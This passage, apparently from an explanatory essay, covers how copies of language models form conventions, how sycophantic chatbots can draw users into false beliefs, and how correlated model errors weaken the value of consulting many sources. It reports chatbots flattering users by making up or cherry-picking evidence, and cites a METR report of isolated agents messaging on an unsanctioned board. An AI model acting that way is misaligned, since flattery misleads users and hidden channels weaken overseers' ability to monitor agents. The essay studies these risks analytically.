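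Some letters won more often than others, even when individual copies had no measurable preference. In a version with only Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, 48.7% on their second and 56.3% on their third. The bias toward M came from how copies reacted to failure. After failing with Q and then M, a copy returned to Q 45% of the time, but after failing with M and then Q, it returned to M 85% of the time. Once M had a small lead, copies met it more often and so chose it more often. Testing one copy with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

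Ashery and colleagues also started groups with one letter already established and then added copies that always used the other letter. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was a single copy in a group of 48. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any such copies. In a similar experiment with people, about 25% was enough. Conventions may therefore be more or less stable among copies of one model than among people or copies of another model.

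In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the results can't be distinguished from the effects of material in the models' training data. The naming game is well known to researchers, so the models may have recognized it and reproduced the expected result. Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that they wanted to study how agreements between pairs become agreement across a group in a standard experiment, not to show that conventions emerge under all conditions.

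The objection is a good reason not to conclude that the models invented convention-making on their own, or that they would do the same in unfamiliar work. It matters less for the mismatch with people, because even if the models had read about the game, Ines could not infer from that which letter they would choose or how many dissenters it would take to change it.

The points may also explain the agreement, since they gave the copies a reason to match. But in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), a group of 24 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed on one of three names without any rewards. The paper also examines whether such a consensus reflects reasoning, bias or chance, which an observer can't tell from the final agreement alone. Agreement among copies of a model is therefore poor evidence that they have found a better answer.

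Real groups of agents may include several models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran naming games that mixed models from seven families, and found that the stronger model's convention took over. The paper's explanation is that language models repeat whatever is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more strongly. These games had no correct answer, so the result does not show that the stronger models made better choices. If the same happened with factual questions, a group could adopt the strongest model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

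Arbitrary letters are very different from the conventions that agents might develop as they work. But communication between agents is already hard to supervise. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

Developers can make unfamiliar conventions less likely by giving agents a fixed vocabulary that people can read, and by checking that the agents use each term as defined. A readable log isn't enough on its own, because Ines could read every M the drones send and still misunderstand what it means. Developers can also test models in groups, not just individually, as Ashery and colleagues recommend.

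### Agreement that feeds on itself

A person and an AI system can use words in the same way and still lead each other into error. One cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users. It can arise when developers train a model on people's ratings, since people often prefer answers they agree with. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how sycophancy could make someone confident of something false. Reports of people developing strange beliefs during long conversations with chatbots motivated the work. A support group had recorded nearly 300 such cases, though that count can't show how often chatbots cause such beliefs.

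In their model, a user wants to know which of two claims is true. Suppose Ines wants to know whether the missing hiker went to a hut or to a stream, and the truth is the hut. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. Ines states an opinion. If she gives the stream a probability of 60%, she says "stream" 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the other answer with probability 2/5.
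3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully.
4. Ines updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Suppose she assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. A report that favours the stream is then 3/5 likely if the hiker went to the stream and 2/5 likely if not, so

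new odds on the stream = old odds × (3/5)/(2/5) = old odds × 3/2

A report that favours the hut divides the odds by the same factor. If she starts from even odds, she will be more than 99% sure of the stream once she has heard 12 more reports for the stream than for the hut.

An impartial chatbot would support the stream in only 40% of its reports, so Ines would probably learn the truth. But if π is 0.8, what she hears depends heavily on what she already thinks. When she gives the stream a probability of s, the chance that the next report supports it is

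0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × s

The chance of a report for the stream is 48% when s is 50%, and 64% when s is 70%. When s is above 52.5%, she can expect more reports for the stream than for the hut. A single report for the stream raises s from 50% to 60%, which is above that threshold. Each step towards the false belief makes the next one more likely, even though the chatbot isn't trying to persuade her of anything in particular.

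Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was significantly more common even when π was 0.1. It happened in half of the conversations when π was 1, because the chatbot then gave the user no information about the truth. A chatbot that made up random claims at the same rate caused fewer such errors, so agreeing with the user added to the harm of making things up.

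Making the chatbot truthful helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which true evidence to report. If Ines says "stream", a truthful sycophant can support her whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence points to the stream, which happens 64% of the time. If she says "hut", it reports evidence for the stream only when both pieces point there, which happens 16% of the time. With π at 0.8, the point beyond which she can expect more support for the stream than for the hut rises from 52.5% to about 76%. This makes her less likely to go wrong, but once past that point she still tends to move further from the truth.

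This version of Ines is "ideal" only in that she updates correctly. She has a false belief about how the reports come about, like the rescuer who thought the search team was infallible. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated an informed user, who knows the chatbot's strategy but not its value of π, and works out both π and the truth from what she hears. She made far fewer serious errors, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, she could tell from the constant agreement that π was high. When the chatbot was also truthful, she had more trouble detecting that it was selecting what to report, and the errors remained significantly more common for values of π from 0.2 upwards.

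An informed user can still go wrong because she can't always tell an honest run of evidence from a selected one. A standard result about Bayesian updating limits how often this can happen. If she starts with even odds and is right about the chatbot's possible strategies, she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π that she thought possible. The high rates in the model therefore depend on users who wrongly trust the chatbot to be impartial. Chandra and colleagues point out that small rates can still matter, because 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

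The simulated user also has no other source of evidence, but a real rescuer could walk to the stream and check. So the model applies best to questions that people can't easily check, or that they stop checking because the chatbot has satisfied them.

Experiments with people support parts of this account. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and trusted the chatbot more. The study doesn't show that people go on to develop delusions.

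*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, reports a closer test, in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about number sequences with the help of an AI system. A person who suspects that the rule is "even numbers going up" learns little from seeing more such sequences, since they would also fit "any numbers going up". A language model's default behaviour hindered discovery and raised people's confidence about as much as instructions to be sycophantic did. People who instead received examples drawn without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often. As in the model of the truthful sycophant, accurate examples misled people because of how the system had selected them.

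Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed it became more sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. A more direct remedy is to stop the user's opinion from affecting which evidence she receives. Ines can ask where lost hikers go without saying what she thinks, or ask for the best evidence against her view. Developers can reward a model for giving the same factual answer whatever opinion the user expresses. In the simulation, either change would bring the share of reports favouring the stream back towards 40%.

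### When many sources make the same mistake

Ines could also consult more sources, but this helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n sources estimate how far the hiker has walked. Each has errors with the same variance σ², a measure of how widely its estimates scatter around the truth, and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

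σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The n correlated sources are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent sources. A hundred would be worth only about 1.25, and adding more could not raise the total above that. But adding one source with independent errors to the original ten would raise the total from 1.2 to 2.2, provided Ines gave it enough weight, so a ranger who has never used a chatbot could help her more than ninety more chatbots.

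The 0.8 is only an illustration, but there is evidence that language models often resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and studied the answers of more than 70 models. Different models often gave strikingly similar answers to questions that have many good answers. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers described time as a river or a weaver.

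Similar answers don't always mean correlated errors. Ten reliable sources will all give the same height for a mountain, and a metaphor can't be wrong in this sense. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, therefore examines cases in which two models are both wrong. On one set of test results, the two models gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. The 60% is not a value of ρ, so it can't go directly into the formula, but it means that agreement between two chatbots is weaker confirmation than it seems.

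Differences between people's views can be useful even when nobody can say in advance whose view is right. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, calls differences between people's models of the world "distributed error detection", because each person is sensitive to different mistakes. A climber might notice that the search plan needs more rope, while a nurse notices that it underestimates the cold. If both first ask the same assistant what matters, they may arrive with the same list of concerns. Takahashi's argument is conceptual and doesn't imply that every difference is useful. If Ines and Tom disagree only because their priors differ, their disagreement may not point to an error either could find.

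Economic models describe how a whole society could lose such variety. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Andrew Peterson models people who can learn from either the full range of what is known or a cheaper AI system that favours common views and leaves out rare ones. Using the system saves each person effort, but together they lose knowledge of the rare views. In Peterson's standard case, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth with a 20% discount on AI-generated content as with no discount.

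Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar describe a different route in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). People who work on their own problems also produce general knowledge that others can use. If an AI system advises them well enough on those problems, they have less reason to make the effort, and shared knowledge can decline even if the advice is accurate. Ines might reach the right hut every time without learning anything about the hills that she could pass on to the next rescuer.

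Both results depend on their assumptions. Peterson's system cuts off rare views by design, while a real system might help people find a forgotten report or read one in a foreign language. People may also notice that rare knowledge has become valuable and look for it. These models identify conditions in which knowledge could collapse, but they don't show that it is collapsing.

There is also evidence that AI systems can give people knowledge they would otherwise lack. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model instructed to argue against it. The model could answer the particular evidence each person offered. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the opposite of a delusional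 spiral, and the model's instructions are a likely reason for the difference.

Access to more accurate sources can make up for some loss of independence. Suppose each chatbot's errors have a quarter of the variance of an ordinary person's, but the chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The average of ten chatbots' answers is then about as accurate as the average of 4.9 independent people's answers. That is a large gain for someone who had nobody to ask, but a loss for someone who would otherwise have asked ten independent people. The effect therefore depends largely on whether people use AI systems in addition to other sources or instead of them.

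AI systems may also help groups make use of their different views. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in the UK privately wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the system used these opinions to draft statements that the group might support. The members then criticized the leading draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

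The system collected each person's opinion before the members had seen one another's, so it started from relatively independent views. But a statement that everyone supports can still be false, and the procedure doesn't check the facts behind it. If all the members had formed their opinions with the help of the same chatbot, the group's statement could have repeated that chatbot's mistake. A rescue team that wants to avoid this could have each member mark a map before anyone consults an AI system, then keep the original maps along with the combined one. If the team follows the combined map to an empty hut, they can still check who had marked the stream.
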